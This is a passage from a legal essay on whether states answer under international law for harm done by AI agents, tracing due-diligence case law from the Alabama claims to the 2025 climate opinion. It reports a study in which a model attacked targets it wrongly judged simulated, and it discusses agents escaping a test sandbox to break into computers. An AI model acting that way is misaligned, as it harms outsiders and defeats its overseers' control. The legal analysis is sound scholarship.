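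Gaeta is more persuasive on causation. The Commission wrote that attribution depends on legal criteria and not on "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". Boutin is right that the commentary requires some human conduct, but the decision to use the weapon seems to meet that requirement. The two scholars reach the same result for any system that officials have deliberately switched on.

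Boutin also argues that a state can breach its obligations before it uses a system. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires a party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. States also have general duties to ensure respect for the laws of war and to protect human rights. Boutin infers that a government must build these rules into its military AI from the start and check the systems it buys, and that failing to question the supplier is no excuse. If tests show that a system cannot comply, continuing to develop it unchanged would itself show a lack of diligence.

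The argument depends on an obligation that already applies during development, as Article 36 does for weapons. For a ministry's office software, a claimant would have to rely on broader human rights duties and would find it much harder to show exactly when the ministry had breached them.

### Can a machine's error be a breach?

Even when an AI system's act is the state's, officials may say that it was an honest mistake. Under the ILC Articles, whether fault is required depends on the obligation in question, so a mistake can rule out a breach of some obligations but not others. For example, the Genocide Convention defines genocide by an intent to destroy a group, so a malfunction alone cannot amount to genocide.

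Many rules do not mention mistakes, and lawyers disagree about whether a mistake affects a state's responsibility under them. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for an attacking aircraft. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. But the UN Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and on a strict reading an honest belief that one is occurring is not enough. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested a narrow exception for honest and reasonable mistakes in defensive reactions that leave no time to deliberate.

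Scholars have a similar dispute about attacks during war. Some believe that the targeting rules implicitly tolerate honest and reasonable mistakes. Gaeta believes that such mistakes do not affect whether a state has violated many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians. If a software fault causes a state's autonomous weapon to strike a school, then on her view the state has broken the ban, while on the other view a court must first ask whether the mistake was reasonable.

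It is not obvious whose mistake that would be. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a recreation of AISI's test, the model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. But the model has no legal duties that a mistake could excuse. The officials who deployed it do have such duties, and they mistakenly expected it to leave outsiders alone. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on what they knew about the model and how they had tested it. AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, so it would have a weaker excuse if it made the same mistake again.

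International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) presents the law as moving towards objective standards, under which a state answers for the foreseeable effects of its cyber operations whatever its officials intended. Courts would then not have to reconstruct anyone's intentions, but this shift is a prediction, and governments have not agreed to it. Objective standards would not remove fault entirely, because a court deciding what was foreseeable will have to ask what a careful government would have foreseen. The need for a clear answer is growing. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper on the Australian Army Research Centre's website, concludes that autonomy raises few new legal questions in cyber operations but makes unintended violations more likely.

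Force majeure is unlikely to excuse the state. Gaeta considers it the only general excuse that might apply when an autonomous weapon malfunctions, but doubts that a state could easily meet its conditions. A state also cannot plead force majeure if it assumed the risk of the situation occurring, and a government that gives hacking agents an open internet connection has probably assumed that risk.

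A treaty could settle the question by stating that a mistake is no defense when a state's own system crosses a red line. Governments might accept this for systems they can choose not to switch on. They would find it harder to accept for automatic air defenses, which they use because people react too slowly.

### What remains for private systems

Under these attribution rules, a host state is responsible for what a private developer's agents do only if its officials directed, controlled or adopted the conduct. Otherwise, under the general law, State B can only allege that State A itself did something wrong, usually by failing to regulate or intervene. That failure is an omission by State A's own officials, so it is easy to attribute, and the dispute will be about what they had a duty to do.

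The Commission wrote that a state answers for conduct outside the attribution rules only if it has given "a specific undertaking or guarantee". States can give one by treaty, either by accepting responsibility for private activity, as they did for private companies in space under the Outer Space Treaty, or by committing to achieve a result no matter who runs the AI system.

The wording of a red line therefore determines whose AI use it covers. A rule that only prohibits states from using AI to break into critical infrastructure covers State A's cybersecurity agency but not a private company in State A. A promise to keep every AI system under State A's jurisdiction from doing so covers both.

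## What have courts required of states whose territory is the source of harm?

In the hospital example, State B complains that State A should have stopped a private developer. Governments have long made similar complaints, including about shipyards, a smelter and a pulp mill. Lawyers use the term "transboundary harm" for damage that activity under one state's jurisdiction or control causes to another state or to areas outside any state's jurisdiction. Courts have usually asked whether the host state's officials did enough to prevent such harm, and have rarely held the state responsible just because harm occurred. Over a century and a half, they have become more specific about what doing enough involves.

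### Britain's shipyards and the *Alabama*

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy obtained warships from private British shipyards, although Britain was neutral. One of them, the *Alabama*, reportedly captured and destroyed about seventy American vessels. After the war, the United States blamed Britain for letting the *Alabama* sail. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, the two governments referred the dispute to five arbitrators and agreed on the rules the arbitrators would apply. A neutral government had to use "due diligence" to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from arming a ship that it had reasonable ground to believe would attack a country with which it was at peace. It also had to use due diligence to keep such a ship from leaving. Britain denied that these rules had been the law during the war, but agreed to be judged by them.

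The *Alabama*'s builders had not acted for the British state, so the case depended on how officials had responded to them. In *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872), Charles Francis Adams and three other arbitrators held that a neutral government must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. American diplomats had warned the British government while the ship was still in Liverpool. The government took no effective steps in time, and its order to detain the ship came too late to be carried out. Colonial ports later admitted the ship several times instead of seizing it. The fifth arbitrator, a British judge, refused to sign the award but agreed, for his own reasons, that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence over the *Alabama*.

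Britain argued that its laws had given it too little power to act. The arbitrators replied that a government cannot justify a lack of diligence by citing its own insufficient legal powers. They also gave no weight to a Nassau court's acquittal of another cruiser, the *Florida*. A host state that had never passed a law on AI testing could expect a similar answer.

Yet Britain was not held responsible for every ship. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel and became a Confederate cruiser near Madeira, and the arbitrators unanimously found no fault on Britain's part up to then. When the ship stopped at Melbourne, men secretly enlisted in its crew. By three votes to two, the arbitrators held that the local authorities had been negligent, which made Britain responsible for everything the ship did after leaving on 18 February 1865. Under an obligation of result, Britain's blameless conduct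 in London would not have protected it from liability.

The arbitrators awarded the United States a lump sum of $15.5 million in gold. They refused to add lost future earnings or the cost of chasing the cruisers. They did not examine in the award whether more careful officials would have saved any particular ship, a question that later became decisive.

### Why lawyers read Trail Smelter both ways

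Sulfur dioxide from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide what it owed for later damage and how the smelter should operate. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 and ordered more research before settling the rest.

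The 1941 final award in the *Trail smelter case*, reprinted in the United Nations' series of arbitral awards (UNRIAA), contains one of the most quoted sentences in environmental law. The arbitrators held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the victim proves the injury by "clear and convincing evidence".

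That sentence does not mention care, so some lawyers read the award as imposing a strict obligation. Other parts of the award support this reading. The arbitrators held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter" and required the smelter to refrain from causing damage in Washington State. They also set operating rules for the plant, including recording instruments and hourly sulfur limits that varied with the weather. They expected these rules to prevent any serious damage, but if damage occurred anyway, compensation would be due even if the smelter had obeyed every rule, once the two governments had arranged how to handle claims. Canada could therefore owe compensation even if no one in Canada had been careless.

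Lawyers who read the award as fault-based point to its authorities. The arbitrators quoted the scholar Clyde Eagleton on a state's duty "to protect other States against injurious acts by individuals", and traced the principle to the *Alabama* case, which was about diligence. They also cited a Swiss dispute over a shooting range near the border between two cantons. The Swiss court had thought it excessive to demand an end to all danger, and required only the precautions a canton would take at a range in its interior.

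The award cannot settle whether the obligation is one of conduct or of result, because Canada had conceded most of the question in advance. The arbitrators noted that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, and Canada did not dispute the general principle. They had to decide how much damage there was and how to stop it, not whether Canada would have owed anything had it been careful. The compensation for future damage is also ambiguous, since it could be reparation for breaching an obligation of result or strict liability without any breach.

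In its 2025 climate opinion, as published by the United Nations, the International Court of Justice named Trail Smelter as the first recognition of a duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm and described that duty as one of due diligence. The fault-based reading has therefore prevailed in the Court, but mainly because of later cases.

### What Albania knew

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered almost no evidence. It put more effort into arguing that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Finally, it argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

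The International Court of Justice (1949) never found out who had laid the mines. It considered the evidence of a plot with Yugoslavia too weak for such a grave charge, so the case depended on whether Albania knew about the mines. The judges refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens in its territory. Control of the waters did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. But a state in that position cannot simply plead ignorance when another state asks for an explanation. Its exclusive control also often keeps the victim from getting direct evidence, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

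The circumstantial evidence against Albania was strong. The mines were new, and Albania had been guarding the channel so closely that its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers that May. After British minesweepers found the minefield in November, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not the mines, and opened no inquiry. The Court's experts calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 meters from the shore. The experts had a small blacked-out vessel sail past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers at the post saw and heard it. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

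Albania's counsel had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known about the mines in time to warn the ships. The judges based the duty to warn on general principles, including every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania would still have had time to warn the British ships, because a lookout had reported them nearly two hours before the first explosion. The Court found that "nothing was attempted" in that time. In a second judgment that December, it ordered Albania to pay £843,947.

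Albania was in breach because it knew of a danger and did nothing, not because it had promised a channel free of mines, so its obligation was one of conduct. Most of the proof that it knew, however, depended on geography. A lookout can see a ship 500 meters away, but an official looking at a data center cannot see what the agents inside it are doing. If State A had no inspectors and received no reports, State B would find it hard to prove what State A knew, and would need a rule that also covered what State A ought to have known.

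### Srebrenica and the price of inaction

The International Court of Justice (2007) applied such a rule in the Bosnian Genocide case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had given those forces money and military support. The court did not treat the killings as Serbia's own acts. It also rejected the charge of complicity, because nobody had conclusively shown that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica while they were still sending aid. That left the duty to prevent genocide, which the Genocide Convention imposes on every party.

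In paragraph 430 the judges classified this duty as an obligation of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed "whatever the circumstances". It is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have helped. How much a state must do depends mainly on its capacity to influence the people concerned, which varies with its distance from the events and its political and other links to those people. It may not break other rules of international law to prevent genocide. A state cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

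Under paragraph 431, the duty to act begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state need not be certain that genocide will occur, which is why Serbia could breach this duty without being an accomplice. But a state that ignores every warning breaches the duty only if genocide is then committed.

The Court had little difficulty finding that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide. No other state had comparable influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, and in 1993 the Court had ordered the government in Belgrade to ensure that forces it might influence committed no genocide. On 14 July 1995, while the killings were under way, the European Union's negotiator Carl Bildt told the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern and pressed him to let aid agencies in. Serbia claimed that it had been powerless, but it could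 not point to any step it had taken.

Bosnia nevertheless received no compensation for the killings. The judges required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Serbia's inaction and the deaths, which meant they had to conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. They could not, so Bosnia received only a formal declaration that Serbia had broken the law.

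Serbia could not use this uncertainty to deny the breach, but the uncertainty relieved it of the need to pay compensation. The problem hardly arose in the Corfu Channel case, because a timely warning would very probably have stopped the ships. It would matter a great deal to State B, because even if State A's regulators had been inexcusably lax, State A could argue that it owed no compensation since better regulators might also have missed the flaw in the sandbox. That argument would fail under an obligation of result, because the break-in itself would be the breach and the damage to the hospital would follow directly from it.

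The Court warned in 2007 that it was not setting out general law for every treaty duty to prevent something. In 2025 it nevertheless used paragraph 430 of the 2007 judgment to explain the duty to prevent environmental damage, replacing "genocide" with "[harm]". Lawyers can now fairly cite that paragraph as the Court's general account of what prevention means, though the 2025 judges did not repeat the rule that a state breaches the duty only if the event occurs.

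### Two disputes over rivers

The Uruguay River forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 2005 Uruguay authorized one of the world's largest pulp mills on its bank, over Argentina's strong objections, and the mill opened in November 2007 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The Statute of the River Uruguay, a 1975 treaty, required each country to inform a joint river commission before approving such works and to protect the river from pollution. Argentina claimed that Uruguay had broken both duties.

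In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina won at the International Court of Justice only on procedure. According to the press release on the case, Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to cooperate with Argentina and the commission while the mills were being planned, but it had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the environment by authorizing the mill that was built. Uruguay had issued permits before giving the commission the required information, which a court could establish from the dates alone.

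On the pollution claim, the Court had to judge whether Uruguay had taken enough care. It found "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had lacked the requisite diligence (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Argentina had blamed the mill for an algal bloom in 2009, but the judges did not consider the link proved. They compared the mill's technology with industry standards and its discharges with the legal limits, and found insufficient grounds to condemn Uruguay. They also refused to reverse the burden of proof on grounds of precaution. Argentina's only remedy was the finding of a procedural breach, and the mill stayed open.

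The judgment made due diligence more concrete. The Court said that due diligence requires appropriate rules, "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and administrative control over public and private operators, and it repeated this passage in 2025. It added that a state has not been diligent if it plans works that may seriously affect a shared river without first assessing their environmental impact. The Court held that general international law now requires such an assessment, although each state decides what it should contain.

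On 16 December 2015, the International Court of Justice decided, in a single judgment, claims that Costa Rica and Nicaragua had brought against each other under that rule. Nicaragua had been dredging the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border, and Costa Rica had been building a road beside the river on its own side. Each accused the other of harming its environment without having assessed the risk.

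The Court extended the duty of assessment from industrial projects to any activity that may cause significant harm across a border. A state must first find out whether there is such a risk and, if there is, carry out a full assessment before work begins. Nicaragua had studied its dredging plans, and the evidence did not reveal a risk of significant transboundary harm, so it owed no further assessment. Costa Rica's road did pose such a risk, because it followed the river for more than 100 kilometers, often very close to the bank, and heavy rain could wash loose earth into the water. Costa Rica commissioned studies after construction had started, which was too late, and the judges did not accept its argument that an emergency excused it from the duty.

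Nicaragua could not show that the road had done significant harm, since it accounted for at most about 2 percent of the river's sediment. The court still declared that Costa Rica was in breach, but it awarded Nicaragua no compensation.

The obligation to assess risk works like an obligation to take a specified step, even though the Court derives it from due diligence. The question was whether Costa Rica had assessed the risk beforehand, and the absence of harm was no defense. Under the same rule, a government worried about a rival's AI laboratories could complain before any harm occurred, though it would still have to show that there was a significant risk to assess.

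The 2015 judgment also held Nicaragua responsible for channels its personnel had dug on land that the Court decided was Costa Rica's. Because the personnel's acts were Nicaragua's own, they violated Costa Rica's sovereignty regardless of whether Nicaragua had exercised due diligence. In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000.

### The elements of due diligence

Two recent advisory opinions bring these requirements together more fully. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave the first on 21 May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states, on greenhouse gases and the duty to protect the marine environment. The International Court of Justice relied heavily on it in its own opinion of July 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) explains that both opinions treat due diligence as a standard for judging how well a state has performed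 some other obligation, not as a separate duty, so a claimant has to identify that obligation first.

The underlying duty arises once there is a risk of significant environmental harm, even if no harm has yet occurred. The Court expects more care as either the probability or the severity of harm increases. This is close to the "exact proportion" standard of 1872, but the judges in 2025 described in much more detail what careful governments do.

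Courts have required a state whose territory is the source of harm to have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. These must cover private companies too.

The Court also expects a state to seek out the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm would be. A state that chooses to remain ignorant does not meet this standard, but one that lacks the means to obtain or act on the science may still meet it. States should use readily available technology that can reduce the risk, although its cost may affect what is reasonable. Scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting. Drawing on a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the Court agreed that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

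Some of the required conduct is procedural. Besides assessing risks in advance, a state may have to notify and consult other states in good faith when a planned activity risks significant harm and their involvement is necessary to work out how to prevent it. For climate change, the Court allowed states to assess many small sources of emissions through a general procedure, but said they should still assess particularly significant projects individually.

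Judges also consider international rules and standards, including non-binding ones. A technical recommendation can therefore help define the care the law requires, even if the governments that adopted it meant it only as advice. The standard of care can also rise for other reasons, such as new scientific knowledge or a country's growing wealth.

The standard varies with a state's capability. The Court expects more from a country with a developed economy and strong institutions than from one without them, but it looks at each state's actual circumstances rather than simply sorting countries into developed and developing. Even a poor state must use the means it has, and no state can cite limited means to justify "undue delay or a general exemption". Likewise, in Corfu, a state with almost no navy could still have sent a warning.

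In paragraph 138 the judges called the standard for preventing significant harm to the climate "stringent" and required heightened vigilance, because they considered the danger universal, urgent and "indisputably established" by science. The 2024 tribunal also called its standard stringent and said it could be even stricter for pollution that crosses borders. Neither court said that due diligence is stringent in general. A claimant seeking the stricter standard for another danger has to show that the danger is comparably grave or well established.

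### Is the standard too vague?

Since at least the *Alabama* award, critics have complained that states cannot tell clearly what due diligence requires, and that judges can decide afterwards whatever seems right. When governments rewrote the rules of neutrality at The Hague in 1907, they dropped the phrase "due diligence", which had become notoriously obscure, and required a neutral state to use "the means at its disposal", a phrase that was hardly more exact. A century later, in *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice used almost the same words to explain due diligence.

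In the courts' view, a standard can vary without being arbitrary. The 2024 tribunal said that an obligation of due diligence does not depend largely on the state's own discretion and can be "highly demanding". The 2025 judges held that a court should decide objectively whether there is a risk of significant harm and whether the state has taken the care required, so a government's sincere belief that it did its best does not settle the matter. They acknowledged that applying the standard "may be a complex operation", but thought the elements they had listed gave enough guidance. Verfassungsblog describes that list as one of the most important parts of the opinions and concludes that a court can determine case by case what diligence requires.

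The reply is only partly convincing. A judge can use a list of factors to decide what to examine, but not how much of each is enough, and a longer list gives each side more to argue about. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out its own list in a separate 2025 climate opinion, with factors such as transparency and the supervision of companies' own diligence. All three opinions were advisory, so none of these courts had to decide whether a particular government had fallen short.

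In the contested cases, judges have readily found against governments that did nothing. Albania gave no warning, Serbia took no initiative and Costa Rica carried out no prior assessment. Judges have found it much harder to decide cases in which a government did something, but perhaps too little. The *Alabama* arbitrators split three to two over Melbourne, and in *Pulp Mills* the claim of insufficient care failed for lack of proof. A host state with a modest but functioning system of AI oversight would fall into this second group, where an injured state is least able to predict whether it will win.

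*Pulp Mills* also suggests that such a case is easier to decide when technical standards already exist. The judges could compare the mill's equipment with an industry standard and its wastewater with numerical limits, so they did not have to invent a measure of good practice. Due diligence is least predictable for a new technology, before regulators and engineers have agreed on such standards.

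## Do states already owe due diligence over AI, and what would it require?

Because no AI red line is in force, State B can complain about State A's carelessness only if an older rule already required State A to be careful. The cases about mines, smoke and rivers point to such a rule, but none of them involved software. An article on Just Security concludes that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents in their territory. Scholars and governments disagree about how well established that duty is.

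### A patchwork of older duties

In *Cyber Due Diligence*, Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) find a "patchwork" of four existing duties that oblige states to protect others from online harm. Under what they call the *Corfu Channel* principle, a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Under the no-harm principle, it must prevent significant transboundary harm. The other two duties come from human rights law and the laws of war. They think all four apply online by default unless states agree otherwise, and that lawyers were wasting their effort on whether a special rule of due diligence exists for cyberspace.

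In *Handle with Care*, a chapter written mostly in 2021, Coco and Dias (2024) extended their argument to AI. Under the *Corfu Channel* principle, State A is in breach if it knew or should have known of an act contrary to State B's rights, failed to take reasonable steps, and the act took place, even if a private company ran the system. They argue that a state often should have known, because AI's failures in situations it was not trained for are well documented. Their example is a government that lets its companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups the software was not trained to recognize.

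This argument treats knowledge of a general weakness as knowledge of a particular danger. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges asked whether Albania knew about a specific minefield. The no-harm principle suits the argument better, because a risk of significant harm is enough to trigger it, even if the activity is lawful. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The principle also covers a small chance of disaster, which is how many people see the risk from advanced AI.

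Coco and Dias weaken their case, though, by adding that a state breaches the no-harm principle only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. That looks more like strict liability than a duty of care. It is also hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, in which the duty to prevent environmental harm arises as soon as there is a risk of harm.

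Human rights law imposes a firmer duty, but it covers fewer people. Governments must protect everyone within their jurisdiction against foreseeable abuses by private companies. Coco and Dias argue that AI's unpredictability does not excuse a government, since knowing about it puts the government on notice. At a minimum, governments need a system for regulating companies and holding them to account. Where lives are at stake, they must also look for possible violations and investigate them.

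If the agents had broken into a hospital in State A, its patients could rely on these duties against their own government. The patients in State B have a weaker claim because they must show that they were within State A's jurisdiction. Coco and Dias suggest that a state's duties may extend to people abroad when it has functional control over their enjoyment of a right. In 2024, however, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar theory in *Duarte Agostinho*, in which young people in Portugal tried to sue 32 other countries over their emissions. A Verfassungsblog article on migration argues that if states must keep activities under their control from damaging the environment abroad, they owe people abroad at least as much. The argument is attractive, but it would make the limits on jurisdiction almost meaningless.

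The fourth duty matters mainly for military suppliers and would not help a hospital in peacetime. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to ensure respect for the laws of war, and Opinio Juris' *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026) interprets this as a duty of diligence that begins when engineers design a system.

### McDonald's objection

McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argued that international law has no general principle of due diligence and that a state owes diligence only where a particular rule requires it. In a case before the International Court of Justice, the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of neglecting an "obligation of vigilance" in territory that Uganda occupied. Congo did not treat this obligation as freestanding but tied it to provisions from seven treaty regimes, and Uganda's responsibility depended on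 its control of the territory.

McDonald also worried that governments might take fewer precautions, such as investigating risks, if lawyers treated them as evidence of a legal duty. Governments investigate risks for many reasons, including cost and the fear of embarrassment.

McDonald's objection weakens the patchwork less than it first appears to, because Coco and Dias also regard due diligence as a standard within other rules. McDonald lists a state's obligation not to knowingly allow harmful use of its territory among the three principles behind Albania's duty to warn ships. If that obligation is a rule in its own right, it can include a standard of care, and the dispute is about how widely it applies.

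On a narrow reading, Albania owed a warning because foreign ships had a right to pass through the channel, and the Corfu Channel judgment does not decide what states owe in other activities. The Court's wording is broader, since it refers to every state and to the rights of other states generally. McDonald could point to the Court's statement in the Bosnian Genocide case that it was not setting out general law on prevention, although the Court has since drawn on that judgment in its climate opinion. The Court has never applied either ruling to a cyber operation or an AI agent.

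Neither side is fully independent of governments that have taken a position on the duty. McDonald worked for a government that doubts the duty exists in cyberspace, and the Japanese government, which supports the duty, funded the research for the 2021 article by Coco and de Souza Dias.

### What governments have said about hacking

Without a judgment, the best evidence is what governments accept. Groups of government experts at the UN agreed in 2015 and again in 2021 that a state should not knowingly let anyone violate international law online from its territory, but they described this as a voluntary norm. The United Kingdom infers from this that there is not yet enough state practice to establish a binding rule. Canada says that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a legal duty as well.

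CCDCOE's *Due diligence* collects the published positions, of which these are a selection.

| Government | Is there a binding duty in cyberspace? | What the government adds |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes, as an obligation in its own right | It covers activity the state should have known about, and the harm need not be physical |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | States have no general duty to prevent cyber operations or to monitor all activity |
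| Ireland (2023) | Yes | A state aware of an identifiable risk must take feasible preventive measures |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Knowledge cannot be presumed, and the measures depend on a state's means |
| Canada (2022) | Undecided | A state that knows of malicious activity should take feasible steps to stop it |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not convinced | Any such duty should require actual knowledge |
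| United Kingdom (2021) | Not established | States should still take practicable steps within their capacities |
| United States (2021) | Not established | A state notified of harmful activity must take reasonable steps |

France, Germany, Japan, Italy, Switzerland and Sweden are also among the supporters, and Israel is among the doubters. Argentina has expressed skepticism too, according to Coco and de Souza Dias. Supporters outnumber doubters, particularly since the African Union adopted its common position. But a customary rule requires general practice that states accept as law, and a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming may be exempt from it. The United States hosts OpenAI and Anthropic, so its doubts matter more for AI than those of most other states.

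China hosts many of the other leading developers. In its 2021 statement, China declared that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for online activities that undermine national security or interests. The language is mandatory, but it is unclear whether it would cover an accident at a private laboratory.

States disagree less once the victim state has notified the state where the agents are running. Suppose State B calls State A while the agents are still inside the hospital's network and identifies the data center they are running in. The Netherlands would consider State A legally obliged to act, and has said it might ask another country to shut down the servers in such a case. The United States also uses the word "must" in its position, even though it denies finding a general legal obligation. If State A ignored the call, hardly any government would defend it, though some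 would hesitate to call its conduct unlawful.

There is much less agreement about what State A owed before the break-in. Most published positions concern stopping an operation that is under way or imminent, and the CCDCOE's analysis excludes a duty of prevention. Ireland goes further, and Austria expects every state to maintain the minimum infrastructure and capacity that diligence requires. But a court could accept that cyber due diligence is binding and still conclude that State A only had to shut down the agents, not inspect the developer's sandbox beforehand.

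Governments also wrote these positions with criminals and foreign intelligence services in mind. Several refer to "malicious" activity, which poorly describes AI agents that nobody told to attack. The Dutch wording fits better because it covers the use of "items or networks" in a state's territory, regardless of who uses them or from where.

Israel has given the most developed argument against applying the due diligence duty to cyberspace. It argues that a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized. This fits ordinary hacking, which can start from any laptop. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, looks more like the power plant because a small number of companies train these models in large data centers. Luo (2026) proposes that states carry out any due diligence obligations they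 have partly through the firms that supply computing power, because these firms can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. Israel's argument becomes stronger again once a capable model's weights are public and anyone with enough hardware can run it.

### Does a break-in have physical consequences?

The no-harm principle could fill the gap before the break-in, because it is about prevention. The International Law Commission set out the principle in a second 2001 text, its articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least to minimize the risk. Later articles require steps close to those a careful AI regulator would take: prior authorization of hazardous activities, an assessment of the risk, and notice to the states likely to be affected.

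Article 1, however, limits the text to activities that risk harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission said it was leaving out the effects of monetary and economic policies to keep the subject manageable. It also required the harm to flow from the activity's physical quality, so a weapons depot qualified because explosives can blow up, but not because somebody might later use the weapons in a war.

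State A can use that example in its favor. A data center is physical, and the articles would apply if it caught fire next to the border. But the intrusion into the hospital resulted from what the software did, not from the building's heat or electricity. State B can point out that ambulances had to turn around and that patients may have died. Those effects are physical, although they were caused through data.

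Coco and Dias answer that the limit was a practical choice about one text and does not define the customary principle behind it. An earlier special rapporteur had written that nobody intended to confine the subject to ecological questions. They also cite instances where states or judges took account of non-physical losses, including anxiety about nuclear damage, the cost of relocating a population, and revenue lost because of where a boundary was drawn. These examples are fairly weak, because anxiety and relocation usually follow from a physical hazard, and the revenue example comes from a single judge's separate opinion. They show that the *damage* need not be physical, but not that the *cause* can be software.

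Governments are also divided on this. Costa Rica believes the duty covers non-physical harm caused through computer networks. Norway applies due diligence to hazardous activities "regardless of the nature of the activity". The case for the no-harm principle is therefore strongest when an AI system damages something physical, such as a power grid or a water supply. It is weaker for a hospital closure and weakest for stolen data.

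### Precaution and the risk of catastrophe

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue more ambitiously that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might destroy humanity. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction by AI in the last group and argue that the principle applies even there.

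They present precaution as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and new technologies. They then connect it to the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from threats by others. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights drew on precaution when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously evaluate certain industrial risks or inform the public about them. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2011 opinion on seabed mining that made precaution part of due diligence.

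The first part is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel in 2006 found no authoritative ruling that precaution was a general principle of international law, and that at least one specialist confines it to the environment. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the main text they rely on, refers to "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Extending those words to a machine that escapes human control requires another source of law, and the argument has to rely mainly on the right to life.

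Even if the precautionary principle applies, it mainly determines when a government must act, not what it must do. A state that funds safety research and one that bans training runs above a certain size could both claim to be taking precautions. Critics of the principle, such as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that it can rule out every option, since regulation carries risks too.

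Precaution is also less necessary than it was when the article appeared. Since July 2026, there has been an established risk that AI agents could escape from a test and break into somebody else's computers, so State B can show this risk without relying on a principle about scientific uncertainty. Precaution remains important for dangers that have not yet occurred, such as a system that nobody can shut down, and the law on these dangers is the least settled.

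### What the Council of Europe's convention adds

A treaty could avoid these arguments by stating the duty outright. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI's risks, but note that it does not specifically address existential risk. The drafters deliberately wrote its principles in very general terms.

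Most of the treaty's duties are obligations of conduct. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights. Under Article 16, these must include measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, which may vary with the severity and likelihood of harm. Each party must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but it doesn't have to impose one. A few provisions require specified steps. For example, a party must provide for oversight and report periodically to the other parties on what it has done.

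The convention is strictest about public authorities and private companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must address the risks but can choose to apply the convention's principles directly or take other appropriate measures. State A could therefore comply in ways that State B would find hard to compare with what other states do.

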